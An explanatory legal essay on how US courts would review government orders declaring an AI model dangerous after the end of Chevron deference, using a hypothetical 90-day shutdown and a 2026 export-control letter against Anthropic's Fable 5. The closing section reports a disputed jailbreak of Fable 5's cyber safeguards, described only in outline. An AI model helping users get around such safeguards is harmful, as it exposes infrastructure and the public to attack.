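# Judicial review of government findings that an AI model is dangerous, after the end of Chevron deference

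## How American courts review government decisions

Judicial review is the power of courts to decide whether officials have acted within the law, and to cancel their actions if they have not. In the United States, most federal orders that bind a company or a person can come before a federal judge, whether they concern a power plant, a drug or an export. The judge decides whether the order was lawful, not whether it was wise, and much of the law on judicial review consists of rules about what a judge may examine and how closely.

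An order against an AI model would go through the same review process. It would rest on a danger finding, which is a government statement of fact or prediction that a particular AI model could cause serious harm. Predicting how a court would treat such a finding has become harder since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to accept agencies' readings of unclear statutes. In 2026 the Court struck down tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers. Two other rulings that year reached opposite results, under different statutes, on the Pentagon's designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Understanding any of these disputes requires a few distinctions that are much older than AI.

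### Four questions

American courts divide a challenge to a government order into separate questions. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, lists three that a court generally considers: whether the action is lawful, whether the agency adequately supported its findings of fact and its discretionary choices, and whether it followed the required procedures. Before reaching these, the court must decide whether it may hear the case at all. Each question has its own standard of review, which is how strictly the judge checks the official's answer.

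| Question | How strictly the judge checks |
|---|---|
| May the court hear the case? | The judge decides afresh, starting from a strong presumption that Congress wants courts to review what agencies do |
| What does the statute mean? | The judge decides afresh; the agency's reading counts only as far as it persuades |
| Are the facts and predictions sound? | The judge defers, asking only whether the agency was reasonable and explained itself |
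| Did the official respect rights and procedures? | The judge decides afresh, but overlooks procedural slips that did no harm |

Lawyers call it "de novo" review when a court decides a question afresh. Under deference, the court gives weight to the government's view instead of working out the point for itself. Congress provided for both in the general statute on judicial review. As the Supreme Court pointed out in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the statute prescribes deference for agencies' policy choices and findings of fact, but none for questions of law.

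The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about the environmental study for a new railway line in Utah, shows how much the two standards now differ. The Court wrote that review of an agency's interpretation of a statute "is de novo," which Walters, in *Janus-Faced Interpretation*, considers the neatest summary of the current rule. For choices that a statute leaves to the agency, the Court told judges not to micromanage anything that falls "within a broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight, 2025). An agency can therefore lose because it misread its statute, however expert its staff are, but it will often win if its statutory authority is solid and the dispute is over a debatable forecast.

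Government lawyers will therefore try to describe a disputed point as a judgment about facts, while the challenger's lawyers will try to describe it as a question of law. When the dispute is over a word like "dangerous", both descriptions can be plausible.

### The Administrative Procedure Act

Most challenges to federal agencies are brought under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which sets the general rules for court review and is codified in Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees* (2021). Nobody may sue the United States without its consent, but since 1976 the APA has provided that consent for suits that seek something other than money damages. A company can therefore use the APA to have an order cancelled, but not to recover the revenue it lost while the order was in force.

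The APA applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in 1992 that the president is not one. People can still bring constitutional claims against presidential acts. The grounds for challenging an order can therefore depend heavily on whether a cabinet secretary or the president signed it.

A challenger must also wait for final agency action, unless another statute allows earlier review. The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) takes its test for finality from *Bennett v. Spear* (1997). The agency must have finished making its decision, and the decision must determine someone's rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. An agency's recommendation to the president usually fails the second requirement. Courts have held that some press releases are not agency action at all, so an official who merely warned the public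 about an AI model might never have to defend the warning under the APA. An order to switch the model off, by contrast, would have legal consequences. A decision can be final even if the agency may later change it. In 2016 the Supreme Court treated a ruling on a landowner's wetlands as final even though the agency could revise it on new information. ACUS's *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a federal handbook, explains that the company need not first appeal inside the agency unless a statute requires the appeal, or the agency's own rules both require it and suspend the decision in the meantime.

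There are two exceptions to judicial review. Congress can pass a statute that bars courts from reviewing a class of decisions, and some statutes give an official such open-ended discretion that a judge would have no law to apply. The Supreme Court has called the second exception narrow.

Once a case is properly in court, section 706 of the APA requires the judge to set aside an agency action that is arbitrary, violates the Constitution, goes beyond the statute, or skips a required procedure. Two further grounds, both about evidence, apply only in particular kinds of case. A court that sets aside an order, a remedy lawyers call vacatur, does not then write a better one in the agency's place. Under section 705, a judge can also postpone an order while the case is pending, to the extent necessary to prevent irreparable injury.

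In arbitrary-and-capricious review, the judge asks whether the agency considered the right factors and gave a reasoned explanation that fits its evidence. The judge does not ask what they would have done in the agency's place. Bolinder (2026) argues that judges should apply a very lenient version of the test, upholding any action that is "reasonable and reasonably explained." But agencies do lose under this test. In *State Farm*, the 1983 case that gave the test its modern form, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a safety rule for cars, partly because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. A judge could see that gap in the agency's reasoning without knowing any engineering.

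Courts apply the substantial-evidence test to findings that an agency makes after a formal, trial-like hearing. The test requires as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as enough to support the conclusion, which can be much less than it would take to convince the judge. Courts normally review findings of fact made outside formal proceedings under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. That test would almost certainly apply to an emergency order that an agency issues within days, unless the statute authorizing the order specified a different one.

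Under either test, the judge works from the administrative record, the material that was before the agency when it decided. The court ordinarily hears no new witnesses and considers no new experiments. The agency must defend the order on the reasons it gave at the time, not on better ones its lawyers think of later. When the finding concerns an AI model, what the government's testers wrote down before the order was issued will therefore usually matter more than what an expert could demonstrate six months later. A developer that wants its own test results to count should submit them to the agency before the decision.

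### Chevron deference

For forty years, judges reviewed agencies' readings of many regulatory statutes in two steps. If Congress had clearly settled the question, its answer governed. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. This rule, called Chevron deference, came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), in which the Supreme Court upheld the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The agency had allowed states to treat a whole industrial plant as one source, so that a plant could add emissions in one place and cut them in another without needing a new permit. Bullock (2024), in *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?*, gives another example. The Department of Energy had power to set standards for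 "small electric motors," and a trade association objected that motors of one to three horsepower were not small. The court found the phrase ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable, so the department won. The rule seems to have helped agencies win. In a study of the federal appeals courts cited by the Congressional Research Service, agencies won 77.4% of the time when judges applied Chevron deference and 53.6% when they did not. The gap may overstate the effect, since judges could decide when to apply the rule, and another scholar who reviewed several such studies found barely detectable differences between deference doctrines.

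Some commentators expected the end of Chevron deference to matter for AI because agencies would have to apply old statutes to new technology. Bullock pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission's power over "unfair or deceptive" practices dates from 1938, and that laws inevitably have gaps when agencies apply them to technology developed later. Judges had deferred to agencies in filling those gaps. AI also fitted the usual arguments for deference unusually well, since it is technical, changes fast and behaves in ways that surprise even specialists. Justice Elena Kagan made AI a leading example at oral argument, saying that Congress would want such questions to go to "people who actually know about AI," as FedScoop reported, and raised it again in dissent. Murdick and Daniels (2024), in *The death of the Chevron doctrine complicates U.S. policymakers' efforts*, added that a partisan Congress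 can hardly write unambiguous laws about complex technology, so new laws will have gaps too. Others expected a smaller effect. *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, noted that the Supreme Court had not relied on the rule since 2016 and that it never governed state laws. The essay warned that agencies would now turn to informal pressure on AI companies, by email and "guidance," which is harder to challenge in court than a regulation.

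Both camps were talking mainly about regulation, where an agency extends an old statutory phrase to cover something new. A danger finding, by contrast, is only partly an interpretation of a statute, and the government no longer receives Chevron deference on that part. The rest is testing and forecasting, which Chevron never covered and on which judges still defer to the government.

### The 90-day order

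The following hypothetical order, about a hypothetical AI model, illustrates how the standards work together.

Government testers give Model M, a new AI model from a US developer, ten attempts at a simulated attack on a power-grid network. Model M completes the attack in 6 of the 10 runs, compared with 1 of 10 for the best publicly available model. Nobody has yet been harmed, but based on these tests the Secretary of Commerce finds that Model M is dangerous and orders the developer to stop running it for customers for 90 days.

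The statute behind the order is left unspecified because the answer varies by statute, but a judge would already treat several of the order's claims differently. Model M's success in six runs is a fact, and to overturn that finding the developer would have to show that no reasonable official could have relied on the tests. The claim that success in a simulation means a real grid is at risk is a prediction, and the judge would defer to it too if the Secretary had explained how the simulation supports it. Whether such a risk is the kind of threat Congress had in mind is largely a question of what the statute means, and the judge must give the Secretary's reading a fair hearing but need not defer to it. Choosing a 90-day shutdown, when the Secretary could perhaps have limited the model to vetted customers, is a policy judgment that the Secretary has some freedom to make, but a judge would want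 evidence that officials considered the alternatives.

A developer with good lawyers would therefore rather argue about the statute than about the power grid. It would still argue about both, and its case would run roughly as follows:

- On its best reading, the statute does not reach an AI model that a US company serves to its customers.
- The order is a completed decision by an agency, and no other law keeps the court from reviewing it.
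- Congress would have spoken clearly if it had meant to let one official switch off a leading AI model.
- A worrying test result, with no attack and no victim, is not an emergency.
- Ten runs on a simulated network do not show that Model M could bring down a real one.
- The Secretary restricted the developer's speech, gave it no hearing and took away the use of its property.
- The court should suspend the order now, because the 90 days will be over before any final judgment.

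## Who decides what the statute means after Loper Bright

The developer's first argument against the 90-day order is that the statute, on its best reading, does not cover Model M. Before June 28, 2024, the Secretary could sometimes have replied that any reasonable reading was enough, but *Loper Bright* ended that defense. The government still has considerable latitude, and how much depends mostly on whether Congress included a few particular words in the statute.

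### The herring case

The dispute in *Loper Bright* was about who pays for observers on fishing boats. A fisheries statute, the Magnuson-Stevens Act, lets the government require boats to carry observers who collect data. It requires three groups, including foreign vessels and boats in the North Pacific, to pay for the observers, and it caps the fee for two of the groups at two or three percent of the value of the catch. It has no such provision for Atlantic herring boats. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, which acts for the Secretary of Commerce, made herring boats hire their own observers on some trips. The agency estimated that an observer would cost up to $710 a day and reduce an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 percent.

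Several fishing businesses sued. The federal appeals court in Washington did not find the statute "wholly unambiguous," so it applied Chevron deference and accepted the agency's reading. A dissenting judge thought Congress had settled the matter by specifying who pays in other cases and leaving herring out. The appeals court in Boston also ruled for the government. The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether to keep Chevron deference, and overruled it six to three. It sent both cases back without deciding who has to pay.

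Chief Justice John Roberts rested the decision on section 706 of the APA, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law." The same sentence covers both constitutional and statutory provisions, and he reasoned that courts should not defer to agencies on statutes any more than they do on the Constitution. Roberts also rejected Chevron's assumption that Congress wants the agency to settle whatever the statute leaves unclear, because many ambiguities are accidental and judges routinely resolve them in cases that involve no agency. On this view every statute has a best reading, and "if it is not the best, it is not permissible." Judges can learn from the agency and the other parties, but they must reach their own conclusion even when the subject is technical.

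Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, replied that section 706 does not name a standard of review for questions of law. The section expressly mentions de novo review elsewhere, so Congress knew how to require it. Kagan also argued that a judge who asks whether an agency's reading is reasonable still decides a question of law.

Kagan's examples are harder to answer than the argument about the text. Congress told officials to restore the "natural quiet" of the Grand Canyon, and it gave the Food and Drug Administration power over any "protein" used as a biological product. Somebody has to decide how many sightseeing flights a day are compatible with natural quiet and whether a particular chain of amino acids is a protein, and a dictionary can't settle either question. "Dangerous," applied to an AI model, looks a lot like "natural quiet." The majority's best answer is that Congress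 can give such a choice to an agency if it does so in the statute.

### The room that agencies kept

After *Loper Bright*, a judge may no longer accept an agency's reading simply because the statute is unclear, but courts still defer to agencies on findings of fact and policy choices. If a court upheld an agency's reading under *Chevron*, that holding remains binding, and the fact that the court deferred is not enough reason to overturn it. For example, the holding in *Chevron* itself, that regulators may treat a whole factory as a single source of pollution, still stands. This could help the government if an order against an AI model rested on an old statute whose key terms courts had already read broadly.

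Skidmore weight also survives. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), a judge gives an agency's reading as much weight as its persuasiveness warrants, considering how thorough the agency was, whether its reasoning is sound and whether it has been consistent. A reading counts for more if the agency adopted it soon after the statute passed and has kept to it since, or if it depends on facts the agency knows well.

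The Secretary's reading in the 90-day order would do badly on some of these tests, because officials would have adopted it within days and for a single case. In 1944 the Court declined to follow a price regulator's view of what counted as a public utility, partly because the view had "hardly seasoned" into settled practice. The Secretary would do better where the reading depends on how attacks on power grids work, though nobody can say very precisely how much better. Kagan predicted that judges would stop arguing about what is ambiguous and start arguing about what "respect" requires. *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026), whose co-author Mulvey was one of the fishermen's lawyers, still lists the weight due to agencies' views among the questions that the ruling left unresolved.

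Express delegation matters most for a danger finding. A statute expressly delegates when its words give an agency the power to define a term, fill in details or judge what is appropriate. The Supreme Court gave examples of each. One provision, on nuclear plants, requires companies to report any defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard, as defined by regulations" of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Another, on water pollution, applies whenever, "in the judgment of" the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, discharges would interfere with water quality.

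Goodson (2025) distinguishes deference from discretion. Under Chevron deference, judges accepted an agency's interpretation because Congress had been unclear. An agency has discretion when Congress has told it to decide, for example, what is reasonable, feasible or in the public interest. A judge who respects that choice is carrying out the statute, which *Loper Bright* permits.

The judge still decides, without deference, whether Congress delegated the power and what its limits are, then checks that the agency stayed within those limits and gave a reasoned basis for its decision. In September 2025 a federal appeals court in New York found such a delegation in the communications statute and upheld a penalty of nearly $47 million against Verizon for breaching the statute's confidentiality provisions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, called the result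 an important example of how the new approach works. Courts also enforce the limits. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a challenge to the fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, Kagan wrote for six justices that the Court must use its own judgment about what power Congress had conferred. The foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* describes how the majority then read the statute as giving the agency much narrower powers than the dissenters thought it did. The narrower reading helped the fund survive because it eased the objection that Congress had delegated too much power.

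### Law, fact and law applied to fact

The meaning of "dangerous" is a question of law, and Model M's test score is a question of fact. Whether a model that completes six out of ten simulated attacks is dangerous is what lawyers call a mixed question, because answering it requires applying the law to the facts. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court gave clear instructions for questions of law and of fact but was evasive about mixed questions.

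The Court deferred to agencies in some older cases and not in others. In 1941 it accepted an agency's conclusion that a railroad with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer." In 1944 it accepted the labor board's view that newsboys were "employees." Roberts explained both as decisions closely tied to the facts, under statutes that had assigned the question to the agency. He added that the Court had often not deferred in similar cases, such as the public-utility case, decided the same year as the newsboys case. He neither overruled the two deferential decisions nor endorsed them as a model.

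Kagan thought the distinction between interpreting a statutory term and applying it made no sense. People learn what "employee" means largely by asking whether it covers newsboys and other particular workers, so a court that defers to an agency about newsboys is deferring on the meaning of the word. She doubted that the majority intended to leave such mixed questions to agencies, but wrote that she would welcome it because it would save much of Chevron deference.

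Two later cases have gone better for agencies than Kagan feared. *Seven County*, decided on May 29, 2025, concerned the environmental study for the Utah railway. The governing statute calls for a "detailed" report, and the appeals court had faulted the railway regulator for leaving out the effects of other projects upstream and downstream of the line. Justice Brett Kavanaugh's opinion, which Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* (2025) quotes at length, treats the meaning of "detailed" as a question of law for the court. It leaves largely to the agency how much detail to include, and about what, because those choices depend on facts and policy. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* page, the Court held that the appeals court had deferred too little and had also misread the statute, which does not require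 an agency to study separate projects. The vote was 8–0, though three justices joined a separate opinion.

A developer could fairly object that *Seven County* involved a procedural requirement. The environmental statute in that case requires agencies to study a project's consequences but leaves them free to approve it anyway. A judge might look harder at an order that takes a product off the market.

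*Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, decided unanimously on March 4, 2026, comes closer to a danger finding. Asylum seekers argued that *Loper Bright* required judges to decide afresh whether undisputed facts amount to "persecution." The Court disagreed. *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) quotes its conclusion that Congress meant courts to defer to the whole mixed determination, including how the statute applies to the facts. According to *Supreme Court Clarifies Standard of Review for Asylum Persecution Determinations*, a note from the law firm Quarles, a court may overturn the result only if "any reasonable adjudicator would be compelled to conclude to the contrary." The justices addressed *Loper Bright* in a footnote, reasoning that the immigration statute either requires deference or delegates the decision.

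The ruling therefore depends on one statute's text and history, and it does not settle how courts should review mixed questions under the APA generally. If the statute behind the 90-day order had a similar review clause, the developer would be very unlikely to persuade a judge that Model M was safe. Without such a clause, a judge would probably first turn "dangerous" into a more exact standard, without deferring to the Secretary, and then ask whether the Secretary could reasonably find that Model M met it. A more exact standard would leave the Secretary less to decide.

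### Three wordings for the 90-day order

Suppose that Congress had written the Secretary's power in one of these ways:

- The Secretary may suspend an AI model that is dangerous.
- The Secretary may suspend an AI model that is dangerous, as the Secretary determines.
- The Secretary may suspend an AI model that completes at least half of its attempts at a simulated attack on critical infrastructure.

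If the statute says only "dangerous," the judge has to choose a meaning. The word could cover a model that is likely to hurt people in ordinary use, or one that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. Model M's six successes are strong evidence under the second, broader meaning. They are much weaker evidence under the first, because few of the developer's customers want to attack a power grid. Under Chevron, the Secretary could have chosen the broader meaning as long as the statute was unclear. Now the judge chooses, probably after considering the rest of the statute, including what else it lets the Secretary do, and how Congress has used the word in other safety laws. The Secretary's technical explanation might well persuade the judge that only the broader meaning makes sense for software that anyone can rent. But if the judge adopts the narrower meaning, proving that the model meets the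 broader one will not be enough to uphold the finding.

Adding "as the Secretary determines" strengthens the government's position, though how much is disputable. The phrase might let the Secretary decide what "dangerous" means, or only let the Secretary find which models are dangerous in the ordinary sense. The provisions the Supreme Court cited as examples of power to define a term are more explicit, since they refer to regulations that define or delimit the term. "As the Secretary determines" is closer to the water-pollution provision, in which an official's judgment triggers the power to act. The narrower reading would still help the Secretary, because it would give a judge a textual reason to defer on the mixed question of whether Model M is dangerous.

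Even under the broader interpretation, if the rest of the statute is about attacks on infrastructure, the Secretary cannot determine that a model is dangerous on the ground that it gives bad investment advice. The Secretary must also explain the determination. Wording this broad also invites an objection under the major questions doctrine, that Congress should speak more clearly before it lets one official shut down a major product.

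A numerical threshold removes most of the argument about meaning. The statute requires half, and Model M completed 60 percent of its attempts. There is still a question of law about whether the statute refers to the score in the government's test or to the model's underlying success rate. With ten runs, the two can easily differ. A model with an underlying rate of 40 percent would complete six or more runs out of ten about one time in six. If the score counts, the Secretary has very nearly won. If the underlying rate counts, the dispute moves to whether ten runs are enough evidence, a question on which judges usually defer to the agency. The threshold also limits the government, because the Secretary could not act against a model that completed four runs out of ten, even if its attacks were far more destructive.

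### The first six months in the lower courts

For most litigants, how ordinary judges use the ruling matters more than what the justices meant by it. Courts cited the case more than 400 times between June 28 and December 27, 2024. *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) examines 270 of the decisions that cited it: all 28 from state courts, all 10 from the Supreme Court, all 111 from federal appeals courts, and the 121 from federal district courts that engaged seriously with the ruling. It excludes roughly 150 other district court decisions that only mentioned the ruling in passing.

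Craig found that the lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time but upheld other agency actions more than 60 percent of the time. Courts were already disagreeing about how much weight to give agency interpretations under *Skidmore*. They also disagreed about whether to defer to an agency's interpretation of its own regulations, a separate doctrine that *Loper Bright* did not overrule. One dispute that Craig followed through several courts was whether a person with a cell phone is a "residential telephone subscriber."

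The 84 percent figure does not measure the effect of *Loper Bright*. Craig thinks courts would have overturned many of these rules anyway. The dataset also includes only decisions that cite *Loper Bright*, and challengers tend to pick rules they expect to beat and, where they can, courts they expect to agree with them. The gap between rules and other actions is more useful here. The 90-day order applies to one company, so it belongs with the other actions, which agencies mostly defended successfully. This should reassure the Secretary only a little, because the category is very broad and most agency orders have far smaller consequences than switching off a leading AI model.

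### The effect on AI regulation

Craig shares the worry of Bullock and of Murdick and Daniels about governing new technology with old statutes. The concern is sound for general rules. Under Chevron, an agency that wanted to base a licensing system for AI models on a phrase from 1938 would have needed only a reasonable reading of the phrase, but now it needs the best one. Roberts also wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, so a developer will probably argue that Congress gave the agency no power over software in 1938. The government would answer, often correctly, that a general word covers new things that fit it.

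Others think that less has changed. Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin warn in *After Chevron*, a law firm's memorandum on agency rules in general, that the decision's significance "should not be overstated." The Hyperdimensional essay pointed to the Supreme Court's neglect of Chevron deference in the doctrine's last years, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Kagan noted that the appeals court in Washington, which reviews a large share of agency interpretations, was still applying the doctrine in 2023. The essay's point about state laws has better support. Craig found that state courts generally treated *Loper Bright* as irrelevant to their own administrative law, so the decision changes little for a state's AI statute.

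Loper Bright probably changed little for emergency orders. By 2024, exceptions had largely limited Chevron deference to readings an agency reached through public notice and comment or in a formal, trial-like proceeding. It also did not apply to questions of great economic and political significance. An order that officials write in a few days goes through neither procedure, and shutting down a leading AI model might well count as a significant question. Even in 2023, then, the Secretary would probably have had to defend the reading of the statute without Chevron deference. Regulators lost more in slower work, such as writing general rules on testing or reporting under statutes that never mention AI.

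The winning side also did not ask judges to second-guess everything agencies do. Bolinder, another of the fishermen's lawyers, favors the very lenient test for agencies' choices.

Congress could also restore some deference to agencies. Roberts relied on the APA, an ordinary statute, so a new AI law could in principle require judges to accept the Secretary's reasonable reading of "dangerous." Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that such deference violates the Constitution whatever a statute provides, and Justice Neil Gorsuch also raised constitutional objections, but the majority did not adopt that view. The safer draft would delegate a defined choice to the Secretary, since all six justices in the majority accepted such delegations as lawful within constitutional limits.

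## The statutes an order could rest on, and whether a court may review it

Congress has not given any official an express power to suspend a dangerous AI model. A Secretary issuing the 90-day order would have to use an older statute written for another purpose, most likely one on foreign-linked property, defense production or exports. A court could apply the ordinary rules of the APA under the first two. The export law, which the government chose in June 2026, largely excludes those rules.

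### Foreign-linked property

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American economic sanctions. A president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest." Presidents usually delegate this work to a department.

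The Supreme Court held in 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. An order to stop running a model would not have quite the same problem, because IEEPA lets officials prohibit transactions. It would be harder to identify a foreign interest in Model M, which belongs to a US developer.

Courts have read "any interest" broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court in Chicago let the Treasury freeze an American charity's assets because its money was meant to benefit foreigners. A foreign customer who pays for access to Model M has a contract with the developer, which is probably enough for the government to cut off that customer. Sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. The government would have a weaker case for cutting off a customer in Ohio. It could point to foreigners who own shares in the developer, but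 a shareholder normally owns part of a company, not part of its software. If a few foreign shareholders were enough, IEEPA would cover most large American businesses.

IEEPA also has exemptions. It gives no power to regulate, "directly or indirectly," personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or the import or export of "informational materials" such as films and publications. The second exemption is known as the Berman Amendment.

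The government lost in the nearest precedents, partly because of these exemptions. In August 2020 President Trump issued orders under IEEPA against TikTok and WeChat, two Chinese-owned apps, and the Commerce Department then listed the transactions it would prohibit, starting with distribution through US app stores. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington suspended the TikTok app-store ban hours before it was due to start. The government argued that it was regulating deals between businesses, not the videos people posted. Nichols thought it was probably regulating the videos and messages indirectly, which the statute forbids. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia agreed about the videos in a case brought by three people who made them. In December Nichols blocked the remaining TikTok restrictions, partly because the department had not considered obvious alternatives. A judge in San Francisco blocked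 the WeChat ban on free-speech grounds. President Biden revoked both orders in June 2021, before any appeals court had decided whether the trial judges were right.

An AI model's answers look like informational materials too. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this argument plausible, and a customer made it in court in June 2026. The government can reply that Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exemption to materials that already exist, while a model composes its answers on request. It did not have that reply in the TikTok cases.

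The developer of Model M could also dispute that the threat comes from abroad. The Secretary would answer that foreign hackers are the threat and Model M is their tool. An existing emergency, declared in 2019, concerns foreign adversaries who exploit weaknesses in American information technology, but the Harvard Law Review essay notes that it was designed to target imports. Commerce relied on that emergency in 2024 to ban US sales of antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company. If a Chinese company had made Model M, the Secretary would have a much stronger case.

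The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not bar challenges under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The TikTok plaintiffs could sue under the APA because a cabinet secretary had issued the prohibitions. In an IEEPA case, however, the government may show the judge classified evidence that the other side never sees. As written, the 90-day order would probably fail under IEEPA as applied to US customers, but would have a reasonable chance of surviving as applied to foreign ones.

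### Defense production

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to perform defense-related contracts before its other work, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. The statute defines national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The Commerce Department already exercises these powers over much of American industry.

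A power to compel includes some power to forbid, since a factory that must serve the government first must make its other customers wait. Under Commerce Department regulations, an allocation directive can require a company to stop producing an item, or prohibit the use of particular services or facilities. During the mask shortage of April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to stop exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval.

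In that case, officials forbade one use of a scarce product so that Americans could use it for a more urgent purpose. The 90-day order would not make Model M available to anyone. The Act also requires the president, before controlling allocation in the civilian market, to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption. A developer can copy software at almost no cost, and the Secretary is not trying to obtain more of it.

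Computing capacity is scarce, however. The Secretary could order a data center to run defense work on the chips that now serve Model M, and the model might go offline as a side effect. That would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act if the defense work were real. If it were an excuse, the developer could cite the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision, which rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question because officials had contrived that reason.

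The Act may be more useful for collecting evidence. In October 2023 President Biden used its information-gathering powers to make developers of the largest AI models report their safety-test results. President Trump revoked that requirement in January 2025. A Secretary with such reports would have a better record to support a finding of danger, but would still need another statute to order the shutdown.

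The Act exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures but leaves the APA's chapter on judicial review in force. A developer could therefore challenge the Secretary's order under that chapter, and would probably win on the meaning of "allocate."

### Exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the Commerce Department control goods, software and technology without a declared emergency. The controls can apply when these items leave the United States, move between foreign countries or change hands within a foreign country. They can also apply to a "deemed export," the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. For example, a California engineer may need a license to show controlled designs to a Canadian colleague in the same office.

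The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules. When it wants to act quickly, BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, notifying it that particular exports need a license from then on. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that BIS has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and that it does not publish them. Nvidia received one in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

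ECRA's definition of an export does not cover a US citizen in Ohio using a US company's model. To rely on this statute, the Secretary would have to redraft the 90-day order as a license requirement for foreign users.

ECRA gives the government a large advantage in litigation because section 4821 of Title 50 exempts functions under the statute from most of the APA, including all of sections 701 to 706. A challenger therefore cannot seek arbitrary-and-capricious review, the usual way to attack a weak danger finding. The exemption also removes section 706, on which Chief Justice Roberts based *Loper Bright*.

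### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had released to the public with safeguards against cybersecurity misuse. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter as requiring an individual license before Anthropic exported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located." The requirement applied "until further notice," and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations.

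The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, but not Americans. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that day.

Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The public learned the reasons from the two sides' competing accounts, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users something like a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

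Anthropic described the same discovery as minor in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it saw were simple, that officials already knew of them, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic complied with the order anyway. Both accounts come from interested parties, and no court heard evidence on either.

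Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was an ECRA provision on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a BIS regulation that requires a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the reported hacking abilities gave the risk finding some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for using the regulation to require a license for every foreign person in the world.

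Lawyers disagreed most about whether using a model remotely is an export. Fable customers sent questions and received answers over the internet, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stayed on Anthropic's servers. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a bill that would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

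The government had two answers. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggested that a model's instructions for a cyberattack could qualify. Foreign laboratories can also query a model many thousands of times and train their own models on its responses, so access may eventually reveal much of what the weights contain. The Harvard Law Review essay found both arguments weak because Lutnick had restricted the models rather than particular responses, and because BIS does not treat giving a foreign national in the United States the machine-readable version of a program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

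Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 for his evidence and the standard he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA prescribes for identifying emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models the same way.

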